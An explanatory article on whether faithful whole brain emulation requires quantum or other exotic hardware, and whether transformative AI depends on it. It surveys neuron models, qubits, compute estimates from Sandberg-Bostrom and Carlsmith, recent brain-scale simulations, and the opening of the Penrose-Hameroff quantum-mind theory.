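# Quantum and other exotic computers for simulating a human brain, and whether transformative AI needs them

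## What is being asked about brains, exotic computers and AI

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a brain's structure in fine detail and use the scan to build a computer model that behaves as that brain would. Nobody has done this for a human brain. Some people think an ordinary digital computer, built from conventional chips, could never run such a model, and that it would take a quantum computer or some other exotic machine. Some of them also expect AI to stay limited until such machines exist.

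### Neurons and models of neurons

A human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with electrical pulses. A neuron at rest has a small voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons push that voltage up or down. Once it passes a threshold, ion channels (protein pores that let charged atoms through) open in a cascade, and a pulse called a spike, about a millisecond long, runs down the cell's output fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where the spike releases chemicals that shift the voltage of the next cell. Much of learning consists of changes in how strongly each synapse affects the next cell.

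Models of the brain vary in how much detail they include. The simplest common kind, the integrate-and-fire neuron, adds up incoming signals and emits a spike when the total crosses a threshold. A more detailed kind, the Hodgkin-Huxley model, tracks the opening and closing of ion channels. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an influential roadmap for the field, lists eleven levels of detail, the finest of which tracks quantum interactions in and between molecules. Much of the dispute about hardware is over which level a faithful copy needs.

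The same roadmap distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces some properties of a brain, from an emulation, which reproduces all the relevant ones, including the internal causes of the behaviour. Suppose a brain in state x(t) receives inputs I, produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)), and moves to its next state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second system with its own rule F simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

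*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

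Even an emulation would not predict a person's future exactly. Three connected neurons are enough to produce chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore proposed a less strict standard, which is that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does only what the person might have done.

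Current work is well short of that standard. Zanichelli and colleagues reported whole-brain models of the fruit fly that reproduce the known behaviour of some circuits. They also reported simulations on large clusters of graphics chips that approach the human brain in size but use much simplified neurons. No method could yet record every spike of nearly every neuron in any animal, so modellers lack the data to set their models' parameters, whatever machine they use.

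The computing such models need is usually measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. One operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. A toy network of 1,000 neurons that needs ten operations per neuron per update, and 1,000 updates per simulated second, takes 10 million FLOP/s to run in real time. Finer detail raises both the operations per update and the number of updates, which is why estimates for a whole brain differ so widely. FLOP/s also leaves out memory and the movement of data between chips, either of which can limit a simulation more than arithmetic does.

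### Qubits, superposition and decoherence

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits. In The Quantum Insider's *Scott Aaronson, Demystifying Quantum Computing* (2024), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained the difference through amplitudes, the numbers that quantum mechanics assigns to every state a system could be in. An amplitude can be positive, negative or complex, and squaring its size gives the probability of finding the system in that state. A qubit with non-zero amplitudes for both 0 and 1 is in a superposition.

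A small example shows why this differs from mere uncertainty. A standard operation, the Hadamard gate, turns a qubit that is definitely 0 into one with amplitude 1/√2 for 0 and 1/√2 for 1. Measuring it now would give 0 or 1 with equal chance, like tossing a coin. Applying the gate a second time without measuring first makes the qubit certain to come out as 0, whereas tossing a coin again leaves the result just as random. This happens because the two routes to 1 have amplitudes of +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, while the two routes to 0 have amplitudes of +1/2 each, which add up to 1. This cancelling and reinforcing is called interference, and quantum algorithms depend on it.

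Suppose a stray photon bounces off the qubit between the two gates and carries away information about whether it was 0 or 1. Through this process, called decoherence, the cancellation fails and the result is again 0 or 1 with equal probability. Builders of quantum computers isolate their qubits, and cool many kinds to near absolute zero, to delay decoherence long enough to compute. A brain is warm and wet, and a central dispute about theories that tie the mind to quantum states is how long those states could last there.

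Qubits can also be entangled, which means that their joint state can't be described by describing each qubit separately. For example, two qubits may have amplitude 1/√2 for "both 0", 1/√2 for "both 1", and 0 for the mixed cases. Each qubit's measurement result looks random on its own, but the two results always match. A full description of n qubits generally takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, so each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes.

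The transistors in a laptop depend on quantum effects, and so does all chemistry, including the chemistry of neurons. A machine is a quantum computer if it keeps superpositions and entanglement intact and manipulates them to carry out a calculation. Finding that some process in the brain involves quantum effects therefore falls far short of showing that the brain is a quantum computer.

Quantum computers are still too small for most purposes. In a December 2025 keynote address, printed as Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025), the physicist John Preskill said that superconducting devices from IBM and Google had over 100 qubits and made about one error in every thousand two-qubit operations. They could perform thousands of these operations in one computation, but a wide range of scientific and commercial uses would need billions or trillions. The way to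 reach those numbers is error correction, which combines many error-prone physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit.

### What a quantum computer can and cannot add

An ordinary computer can compute anything a quantum computer can. It can store the whole list of amplitudes, update it gate by gate, and arrive at the same probabilities. But the list becomes too long to store as qubits are added. Thirty qubits need about a billion amplitudes, which fit on a good laptop. Fifty need about a million billion, and three hundred would need more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

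So the advantage is speed, and its size depends on the task. In SciTechDaily's *Quantum Computers Just Reached the Holy Grail* (2025), the engineer Daniel Lidar explained that with an exponential speedup, the gap between the two kinds of machine roughly doubles with every variable added to the problem, rather than staying at a fixed factor such as a hundred. A quadratic speedup is much smaller. It cuts the search of an unsorted list of a million entries from up to a million steps to about a thousand.

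Measuring a quantum computer returns only one outcome, so it cannot simply try every answer at once and pick the best, as is popularly imagined. Without further work, that outcome is random. As Aaronson (2022) put it in *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?*, the programmer has to arrange interference that concentrates amplitude on the right answer without knowing which answer that is. Exponential speedups are rare because few known problems have the structure to allow this. These include factoring large numbers, some related problems in algebra and, most relevant to brains, simulating quantum physics and chemistry.

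A theorem from November 2026 further narrows the range of problems on which a quantum computer might have a large advantage. An internal Claude model, running in the research system of the startup Physical Superintelligence, proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The theorem shows that to answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits, a quantum computer does not, for most strings, need vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, stressed that the result does not affect the simulation of physics and chemistry, so someone who thinks a brain model must include quantum chemistry can still appeal to a real quantum advantage.

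The question about brains is therefore mainly whether simulating one is feasible. Theorists distinguish what a machine can compute at all from how much time and memory the computation takes. Under the physical Church-Turing thesis, the usual starting point for what is computable, a Turing machine (an idealised ordinary computer with unlimited memory) can compute anything that a physical system can. If that holds for brains, an ordinary computer could in principle emulate one. Sandberg and Bostrom built their case on the thesis but added that it does not show the computation to be feasible. They thought that simulating every particle in a brain, including its quantum mechanics, would plausibly be enough even if quantum-mind theories are right, but that the necessary computing power might never be available.

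*Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics* describes the thesis as an empirical statement rather than a theorem, so it could be false. A brain that did something no Turing machine can do would refute it. Quantum computers couldn't simulate such a brain either, because they can compute only what ordinary computers can. A brain simulation would therefore need a quantum computer only if the brain's workings are computable, impractically slow to compute on ordinary chips, and of the particular kind that quantum computers speed up.

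### Transformative AI

The other half of the subject is AI's effect on the world. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which an AI system can meet in any of these ways:

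- it can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
- it can do the jobs that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time employment, or more than half of all wages, at a cost similar to that of human workers;
- it is itself the driving technology, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The definition is based on consequences, so it does not require consciousness or emotion, and it allows for systems that lack many human abilities. Karnofsky wrote that there are many possible paths to such AI, some of which do not involve replicating most of the brain's functions. His later essay series on Cold Takes, *The Most Important Century*, concentrates on AI that automates scientific and technological progress, and treats "digital people", minds copied into software, as a separate development with enormous effects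 of its own. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who came across the short definition misunderstood it.

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about brains, quantum computers and the future of AI tend to slide between three claims:

- Simulating a human brain closely requires exotic hardware.
- A simulated brain would be enough for human-level AI.
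- Transformative AI requires either a simulated brain or exotic hardware.

Physics and neuroscience bear most directly on whether a close simulation of a brain needs exotic hardware. Whether that simulation would be human-level AI depends on how much of the brain's function it captures. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success includes a model that only reproduces brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep, and such a model couldn't do a person's job. A model higher on the scale has the full range of human behaviour and learning. It would be human-level AI almost by definition, though it might be slow and expensive.

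Neither claim implies that transformative AI has to wait for a brain simulation or an exotic computer. Suppose that a faithful brain model does need a quantum computer, and that such a model could do anything a person can. Suppose also that a company trains a program on ordinary chips to read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments. If the program speeds up research enough to change the economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did, it is transformative AI, even though it doesn't simulate a brain. Ruling this out takes a separate argument that such work requires a copied brain or can't be done on ordinary chips.

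Even if ordinary computers turned out to be adequate for brain emulation, emulation would not necessarily be near, because the brain scan and the biological data might still be missing.

### A question on LessWrong

Chris Hallquist started the discussion *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?* on LessWrong, a forum for debate about reasoning and AI, while writing an article on whether robots could take all human jobs. Hallquist had come across many people who claimed, roughly, that no computer could reproduce human intelligence. A couple of times, someone had made the milder suggestion that human-level AI might need quantum computing. That suggestion had come from interested amateurs, some with real knowledge of computing, but never from academics. Hallquist asked whether any academics held the view.

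Hallquist did not hold the view that AI needs quantum computers, but sketched how a defender might begin. The argument would start from brain emulation and the fact that the computation needed for quantum-chemistry models grows exponentially with the number of atoms. That is a serious starting point, because chemistry is one of the few things that quantum computers do speed up. Its weak step is the assumption that a brain model has to include chemistry in such detail, and Hallquist expected that acceptable approximations would be found. Hallquist also knew of no algorithm central to AI that would be impossible to run without a quantum computer but possible with one.

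The replies help to explain why the position lacks academic defenders. One commenter pointed out that ordinary computers can simulate quantum ones with an exponential slowdown, and another answered that such a slowdown basically means it can't be done. Both were right, so the position is narrow. It requires AI to be too hard for ordinary machines but still easy enough for quantum ones. The physicist Roger Penrose, the best-known academic critic in this area, makes the stronger claim that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything computable. Commenters noted that this would require a machine more powerful than any quantum computer.

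Other commenters distinguished human-like AI from human-level AI. They suggested that quantum states might matter for consciousness but not for intelligence, or that an AI might reach the same results as a quantum brain by another method. The independent philosopher David Pearce, who joined the thread, was the closest it had to a defender. He argues that only quantum coherence in the brain can explain how separate neurons give rise to one unified experience. He predicts that digital computers will never have such experience or efficiently do the real-world tasks that depend on it. But he accepted that an ordinary computer could model a roundworm's nervous system.

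A forum thread is a poor way to survey opinion, and one participant guessed that most supporters of quantum-mind theories would answer yes to Hallquist's question if asked.

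## How much detail a brain simulation needs and what it costs on ordinary computers

Whether an ordinary computer can run a faithful model of a brain depends on how detailed the model has to be. The largest machines can already simulate the spikes of as many neurons as a human brain has, but no foreseeable machine could simulate every molecule. The estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap range from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, and most of that spread comes from uncertainty about biology rather than about computers.

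### The roadmap's eleven levels

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted their levels from a list that John Fiala presented at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. From level 5 down, each level generally keeps what the level above it tracks and adds something smaller. The table gives their estimates of the memory and speed a model of a human brain would need to run in real time. The question marks are theirs.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s |
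|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Information processing in the abstract, as in early AI programs | ? | ? |
| 2. Brain regions | About 100,000 regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | ? |
| 3. Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking neurons | Each neuron's spikes and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages along each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
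| 6. Metabolites | Concentrations of small molecules, including the transmitters that synapses release | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteins | Protein concentrations and the activity of genes | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states of proteins that have joined together | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Location of complexes | Where those complexes sit inside the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random motion of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |
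| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | ? | ? |

Each speed is the number of things tracked, times the operations per update, times the updates per second. For metabolites, Sandberg and Bostrom divided the brain's neurons into 10¹⁶ compartments, which are stretches of cell small enough to treat as uniform. With 100 metabolites in each, the model tracks 10¹⁸ concentrations. Updating one takes about 1,000 operations, and the model updates all of them 10,000 times a second, which requires 10¹⁸ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP/s. At one byte per concentration, the model needs 10¹⁸ bytes of memory, or a million terabytes.

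The row for spiking neurons gives a total of 10¹⁸, but its factors (10¹⁵ synapses, 10 operations and 1,000 updates a second) multiply to 10¹⁹. The printed figure would be right with 10¹⁴ synapses, a count that some later simulations use. The electrophysiology row lists 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond but multiplies by 10,000 updates a second, as if each update took 1,000 operations. Using the listed rate per millisecond gives 10²¹ instead of 10²². Both discrepancies are small compared with the gaps between levels. Sandberg and Bostrom offered the figures only as orders of magnitude, and estimated that a tenfold error would move their forecasts by about five years.

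On the slower of their two trends for computer prices, a billion dollars would buy a computer able to simulate a brain at the level of spiking neurons in about 2023, electrophysiology in about 2049 and metabolites in about 2068. The date for spiking neurons held up well. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, supercomputers reached 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in the 2020s, at a typical cost of around $600 million. The faster trend gave a date of 2008 for spiking neurons, which was much too early.

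The first version of xAI's Colossus, an AI cluster of 100,000 chips, could in theory perform about 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second. That exceeds either figure for spiking neurons. Simulating electrophysiology would take a hundred such clusters, and simulating metabolites would take 100,000. Simulating single molecules would take 10²³ clusters, because the model has to track 10²⁵ molecules and update them every femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Zanichelli and colleagues thought it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron at this level for a useful length of time. Molecular simulations cover a few microseconds at most, while processes in ion channels often take milliseconds or longer. Such simulations are more likely to supply numbers for coarser models.

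Down to level 10, the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts. At level 11, it can grow exponentially if the parts are entangled. Sandberg and Bostrom listed the requirement for this level in qubits but gave no total. Only this level gives a clear reason to use a quantum computer. If a faithful model needed metabolites or proteins, the obvious remedy would be a much bigger ordinary computer or a more efficient way of doing the same arithmetic.

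### Where finer detail stops mattering

Emulation on an ordinary computer depends on scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour can be predicted without tracking the smaller scale. For example, an emulator can reproduce what a program does on an electronic computer by copying its operations on bits and ignoring the currents in the transistors. Turbulent water lacks scale separation because small and large eddies keep affecting each other, so a model that leaves out the small ones soon gets the large ones wrong.

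In the brain, the cut-off might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule for how the synapse's strength changes could replace the underlying chemistry. It might also lie between single molecules and concentrations, so that a model could track how much of a substance a compartment holds without following each molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a cut-off at the level of minicolumns, small columns of neurons in the cortex, was less likely.

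A model of a single neuron can be greatly simplified and still reproduce how real neurons fire. The Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about 1,200 operations to simulate one millisecond, and it reproduced 19 features of real firing in a comparison by Eugene Izhikevich, which the roadmap reprints. Izhikevich's own model, which replaces the ion channels with two variables chosen to give the same patterns, reproduced 21 features with 13 operations. If the rest of the brain depends only on each neuron's spikes, nearly all of the Hodgkin-Huxley model's extra computation is unnecessary. But the comparison covered only a neuron's cell body, without its branches or synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues also noted that the simpler model's behaviour changes with the length of the time step, and that running it accurately can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond.

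There are good reasons to think that a brain simulation needs finer detail than neurons' spikes. The branches that receive a neuron's inputs can combine them in ways that a single sum cannot, so one neuron may act like a small network. About 200 chemical species take part in strengthening and weakening synapses, and long-term changes also require genes to switch on and off. Small events can also have large effects. In experiments, stimulating a single neuron has influenced an animal's decisions about what it senses. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2002 that the brain's computing elements might be its proteins, which led to an estimate of 10²³ operations a second.

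Noise is a reason to expect that a brain simulation doesn't need to track single molecules. Molecules in a cell jostle at random, and the brain works in spite of it. If random motion scrambles a microscopic detail within a fraction of a second, the brain can hardly use that detail to store a memory or make a choice, so a model could replace it with random numbers that have the right statistics. The chemistry of synapses may also be highly redundant. Sandberg and Bostrom cited work suggesting that the 200 chemical species may carry out only a few core functions, with the rest there for reliability and fine-tuning.

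The 2007 workshop ended with an informal poll on the level of detail emulation would need. The consensus was levels 4 to 6, from spiking neurons to metabolites. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, although later ones could mostly run at levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to one person's brain, and that ion channels and adaptation in proteins would probably raise the requirement to level 6 or finer. The poll is weak evidence because it covered a small group of invited people, several already known for their interest in emulation, and nobody had an experiment that could decide between the levels.

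Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without a cut-off below which detail could be ignored. A model at any chosen level would miss influences from the level below, so it couldn't reproduce the brain's internal causes. Models of particular circuits could still be useful to science. In practice, a cut-off only at the level of single molecules would be almost as bad, because the simulation would need so much computing power.

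Experiments could settle much of this. Researchers could build the most detailed model they can run of a small piece of nervous system, remove detail step by step, and see when its behaviour changes. Zanichelli and colleagues recommended this kind of strategy in the roundworm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, using measurements of wiring, activity and molecules from the same individual animals.

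### Mandelbaum's doubts

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum asked whether copying a person's connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, would copy the mind. He thought it probably wouldn't, mainly because the map leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond to their inputs. They can silence a whole circuit, or make a neuron that fires steadily fire in bursts instead. In the roundworm, they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can rapidly bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations, probably without changing any connections.

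The argument is strong against any plan to model only the wiring, but weaker against the roadmap, which includes modulation at level 5 and transmitter concentrations at level 6, both within the range the workshop favoured. If modulators matter as much as Mandelbaum thinks, the computing power needed for an emulation rises from around 10¹⁹ FLOP/s to between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

Mandelbaum anticipated this kind of reply and called it subneural functionalism. On this view, the mind still depends on what the brain's parts do, but the relevant parts are smaller than neurons. He answered that the reply gives up the main attraction of emulation, which was that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it in depth. The smaller the relevant parts, the more engineers would have to measure and understand. A copy that had to be accurate to the molecule would be out of reach for a very long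 time and might never be computable in practice.

Mandelbaum also questioned whether a simulation would be conscious, however detailed it was. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when many processes, such as speech and reasoning, can draw on it, and a computer model could meet that condition. According to the biological theory, which the philosopher Ned Block defends, consciousness depends on the brain's biological mechanisms, including the way it converts signals between electrical and chemical form. Block's evidence includes an experiment in which people glimpse three rows of four letters. Without a cue, they can report only three or four letters in all, but if they are cued to any one row just afterwards, they can report three or four letters from that row. Block concludes that they consciously see all twelve, although most never become available for report.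 Mandelbaum claimed only that the biological theory is one of the few serious theories available, not that it is true. If it is true, using a quantum computer would not help, because it is not made of living neurons either.

Mandelbaum then concluded that an emulation that felt nothing might have no motives and do nothing, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. But an emulation is meant to reproduce every cause of a person's behaviour, and if it does, it will look for food whether or not it feels hunger. The worry applies only to a model that leaves out some of those causes, such as one that includes the brain's wiring but not its dopamine.

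### Matching what a brain can do

Many questions about AI depend on what a brain can do, and matching those abilities may take far less computing than copying the brain. Similarly, a program can add two numbers in one operation, while simulating the currents in a pocket calculator as it adds them could take millions of operations.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He relied most on what he called the mechanistic method, which estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce its performance. This resembles the roadmap's approach, but the model can leave out anything the tasks don't depend on, including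 whatever makes one person's memories different from another's.

If a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second, and working out the effect of each spike takes 1 to 100 operations, multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith found the same range plausible. It is lower than the roadmap's estimate for the spiking level, largely because it counts operations only when a spike arrives, whereas the roadmap's model updates every synapse a thousand times a second. Carlsmith knew of reasons why the requirement might fall above or below this range, and found the reasons for a lower figure stronger.

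Carlsmith's functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. If a program needs 10¹² FLOP/s to match tissue that makes up a thousandth of the brain, the whole brain should need around 10¹⁵. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier used the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, to estimate about 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this method less weight because the retina may not be typical of the brain, nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does, and it is unclear how much computing a full replacement for either would take. He treated estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that his main range was not much too low. Some neural-network models of retinal cells gave higher estimates, but he trusted those even less.

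Carlsmith also considered estimates based on the brain's internal communication, which he did not vet, and an upper limit based on the brain's energy use. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. In 2020, a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could perform around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so about ten of them would provide 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

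These estimates are Carlsmith's own judgements, and he stressed that the evidence behind them was far from conclusive. He had not tried to consult a representative sample of experts, and thought that those who agreed to talk might favour low estimates. He also assumed enough memory and fast enough connections to keep the processors busy. The estimates cover only running the software, not creating it, and training an AI system takes far more computing than using it once.

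His answer and the roadmap's are compatible. A faithful copy of a person might require simulating every metabolite, at 10²⁵ FLOP/s, even if a different program could do that person's job on a few ordinary chips.

### Brain-sized simulations on ordinary machines

Zanichelli and colleagues updated the hardware estimates for two kinds of model. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons whose charge leaks away between inputs. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley ion channels and lets each synapse briefly weaken or strengthen with use. On these estimates, a worm's or fly's nervous system fits on one modern graphics chip (GPU), a mouse brain needs a small cluster, and a human brain needs a large one, which a system such as Colossus could handle. Neither model includes the lasting synaptic changes that store memories, so neither could retain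 anything new for long. The team warned that reproducing the biology faithfully might take hundreds of compartments per neuron.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates on its website that simulating a mouse brain requires 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and that a human brain requires 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes and about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A chart in the full report gives the same memory for the mouse but only about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is lower by a factor of 50 to 100. At the chart's 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, one Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip, with 288 gigabytes of memory, could hold 10 to 19 million neurons. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so it would need four to eight chips to hold it, even though a single chip could do all the arithmetic on the chart's estimate.

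Memory and the links between chips are now the main hardware limits because they have improved more slowly than processors. Peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. These limits slow brain models more than many other programs, because each neuron sends its spikes to thousands of others, many of them on different chips, and each message is tiny.

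Researchers have run spiking networks with as many neurons as a human brain. A Chinese team led by Jianfeng Feng built the Digital Twin Brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, on 14,012 GPUs. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026), from another Chinese group, reports a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen.

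The LineShine run shows that arithmetic is only a small part of the difficulty. It sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the processors it used. The average message between processes held 357 bytes, but the machine's network works efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes, so Feng and colleagues bundled messages heading the same way. They also used the natural delay before a spike reaches its target to send some spikes early, so that the data travelled while the processors were busy.

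The simulation saved memory by regenerating synapses with a fixed procedure whenever it needed them, instead of storing them all. This works when a repeatable procedure generated the connections. A person's wiring is shaped by a lifetime of learning and follows no such procedure, so a computer would have to store it.

A European group that includes Markus Diesmann of the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has similar plans for JUPITER, the centre's supercomputer. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) projected that their software could fit 20 billion neurons, about as many as in the human cerebral cortex, and 100 trillion synapses on it. They based this on simulations on an Italian machine, Leonardo, which used up to 1,024 GPUs with 225,000 neurons on each, or about 230 million neurons in total. For larger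 networks, the team had a few processors each build their share of the network, without running it, and measured the time and memory this took. Futurism's *Computer Brain* was less precise and gave the impression that the team had already shown the full-size network running on JUPITER.

The computational neuroscientist Thomas Nowotny told New Scientist, as reported by Futurism, that simulating something the size of a brain is not the same as simulating a brain. The details of these projects support his objection. The network that Golosio and colleagues used for their scaling tests has just two populations of neurons, one that excites and one that inhibits, with random connections between them. The two Chinese models are closer to anatomy because their builders used brain scans to set how strongly different regions connect, but such scans cannot show individual synapses. The Digital Twin Brain's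 activity correlated at 0.75 with real scanner recordings across the cortex, but those recordings average over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time, so many different wirings could fit them equally well.

These runs establish that the number of neurons and synapses no longer rules out a human-scale model on ordinary hardware, at least at the spiking level and running slower than real time. A sceptic about ordinary computers now has to argue that spiking models are too coarse.

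### Why even the worm is unfinished

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986 and have since mapped about ten complete nervous systems. A single GPU has far more computing power than a spiking model of the worm needs, and enough for a much more detailed model. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues found that the best models, which place a simulated nervous system in a simulated body, reproduce only basic behaviours, which a shortage of computing power cannot explain.

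The modellers lack measurements. A wiring diagram shows that two neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects the other or which chemicals alter that effect. Recordings of activity would help, but the best ones cover only about half of the worm's neurons at once. Even complete recordings might not be enough, because different settings of a model can produce the same activity. To tell these settings apart, experimenters have to switch particular neurons on or off and watch how the others respond.

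Researchers have complete, checked wiring diagrams for both sexes of the fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. Models of the whole fly brain have correctly predicted which circuits take part in feeding and grooming. In the larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons, recordings cover about 80% of the brain but are too slow to capture individual spikes. The ZAPBench benchmark uses such recordings to test how well models can predict thirty seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons from the previous ten seconds.

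Simulations of mammalian brains cover far more tissue than anyone has mapped in detail. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, has run a model of the entire mouse cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has mapped synapse by synapse is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole brain, so the model's builders had to infer most of its connections. The largest piece of human brain mapped this way is about the same size. The first release of that map contained roughly 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked 104 of them.

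Some of the missing measurements may be avoidable. In mouse cortex, researchers found that the size of a synapse under the microscope reliably predicts its strength. If other properties can also be inferred from structure, a good enough scan could replace many recordings that nobody knows how to make in a large brain.

The three-page summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* concludes that the main barrier is experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. It suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, with one project costing in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. For a human brain, it envisages an international effort that is a decade or more away and would cost more than $10 billion.

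A defender of exotic hardware could argue that worm models fall short because they leave out molecular or quantum processes that no ordinary computer could handle. Present evidence cannot exclude this but gives it little support, because nobody has yet run a worm model whose settings all came from measurement. Such a model would need little computing power. If it still failed to behave like the worm, that would be evidence that the missing detail is at a finer level than the model includes.

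## Whether the brain relies on lasting quantum states

If a fully measured worm model still failed, one possible reason would be that neurons depend on quantum states the model left out. In one detailed proposal for how they might, Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff place the states in protein tubes inside neurons. In another, the physicist Matthew Fisher places them in the nuclei of phosphorus atoms.

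### Quantum effects, lasting states and computation

A brain model can usually reduce the quantum mechanics of a neuron's chemistry to a few numbers. For example, the structure of an ion channel determines how fast it opens at a given voltage. Once an experimenter has measured that rate, a Hodgkin-Huxley model can use it without representing the channel's electrons.

The weakest claim about a quantum brain is that some process in nerve tissue shows a quantum effect, such as a reaction whose speed depends on the magnetism of an atomic nucleus. A stronger claim is that a superposition or an entangled state lasts long enough to influence a neuron's signals, which take about a millisecond or more. The strongest is that the brain computes with such states.

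The hardware needed to simulate a brain depends partly on how long its quantum effects last. A quantum effect may last only a billionth of a second and change only a reaction rate, which an ordinary computer can handle like any other rate. Lasting entanglement among many particles would be much harder for an ordinary computer to simulate.

### The Penrose–Hameroff theory

Penrose was looking for physics that could explain the non-computable insight he attributes to people. In the 1990s, he and Hameroff developed a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński restated it in their 2002 paper *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*

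In Orch OR, quantum computation takes place in microtubules, hollow cylinders about 24 nanometres wide that form part of a cell's internal scaffolding. Their walls consist of 13 columns of the protein tubulin. Each tubulin unit can take different shapes, depending on an electron in a water-repelling pocket inside it. According to the theory, a unit can be in a superposition of two shapes, and many units can share one quantum state and act as the qubits of a quantum computer. In this account, a gel forms around the microtubule and isolates it during the computation, then turns liquid again so that the result can affect the rest of the cell.

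Gravity ends the computation. Mass curves space and time, so a protein in two shapes at once would produce two slightly different curvatures at once. Penrose proposed that such a state is unstable and collapses by itself into one of the two shapes after a time of roughly

τ ≈ ħ / E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. More mass, or a larger displacement, increases E and shortens the wait. Penrose and Hameroff identify these collapses with moments of conscious experience. In their view, the outcomes are neither random nor computable.

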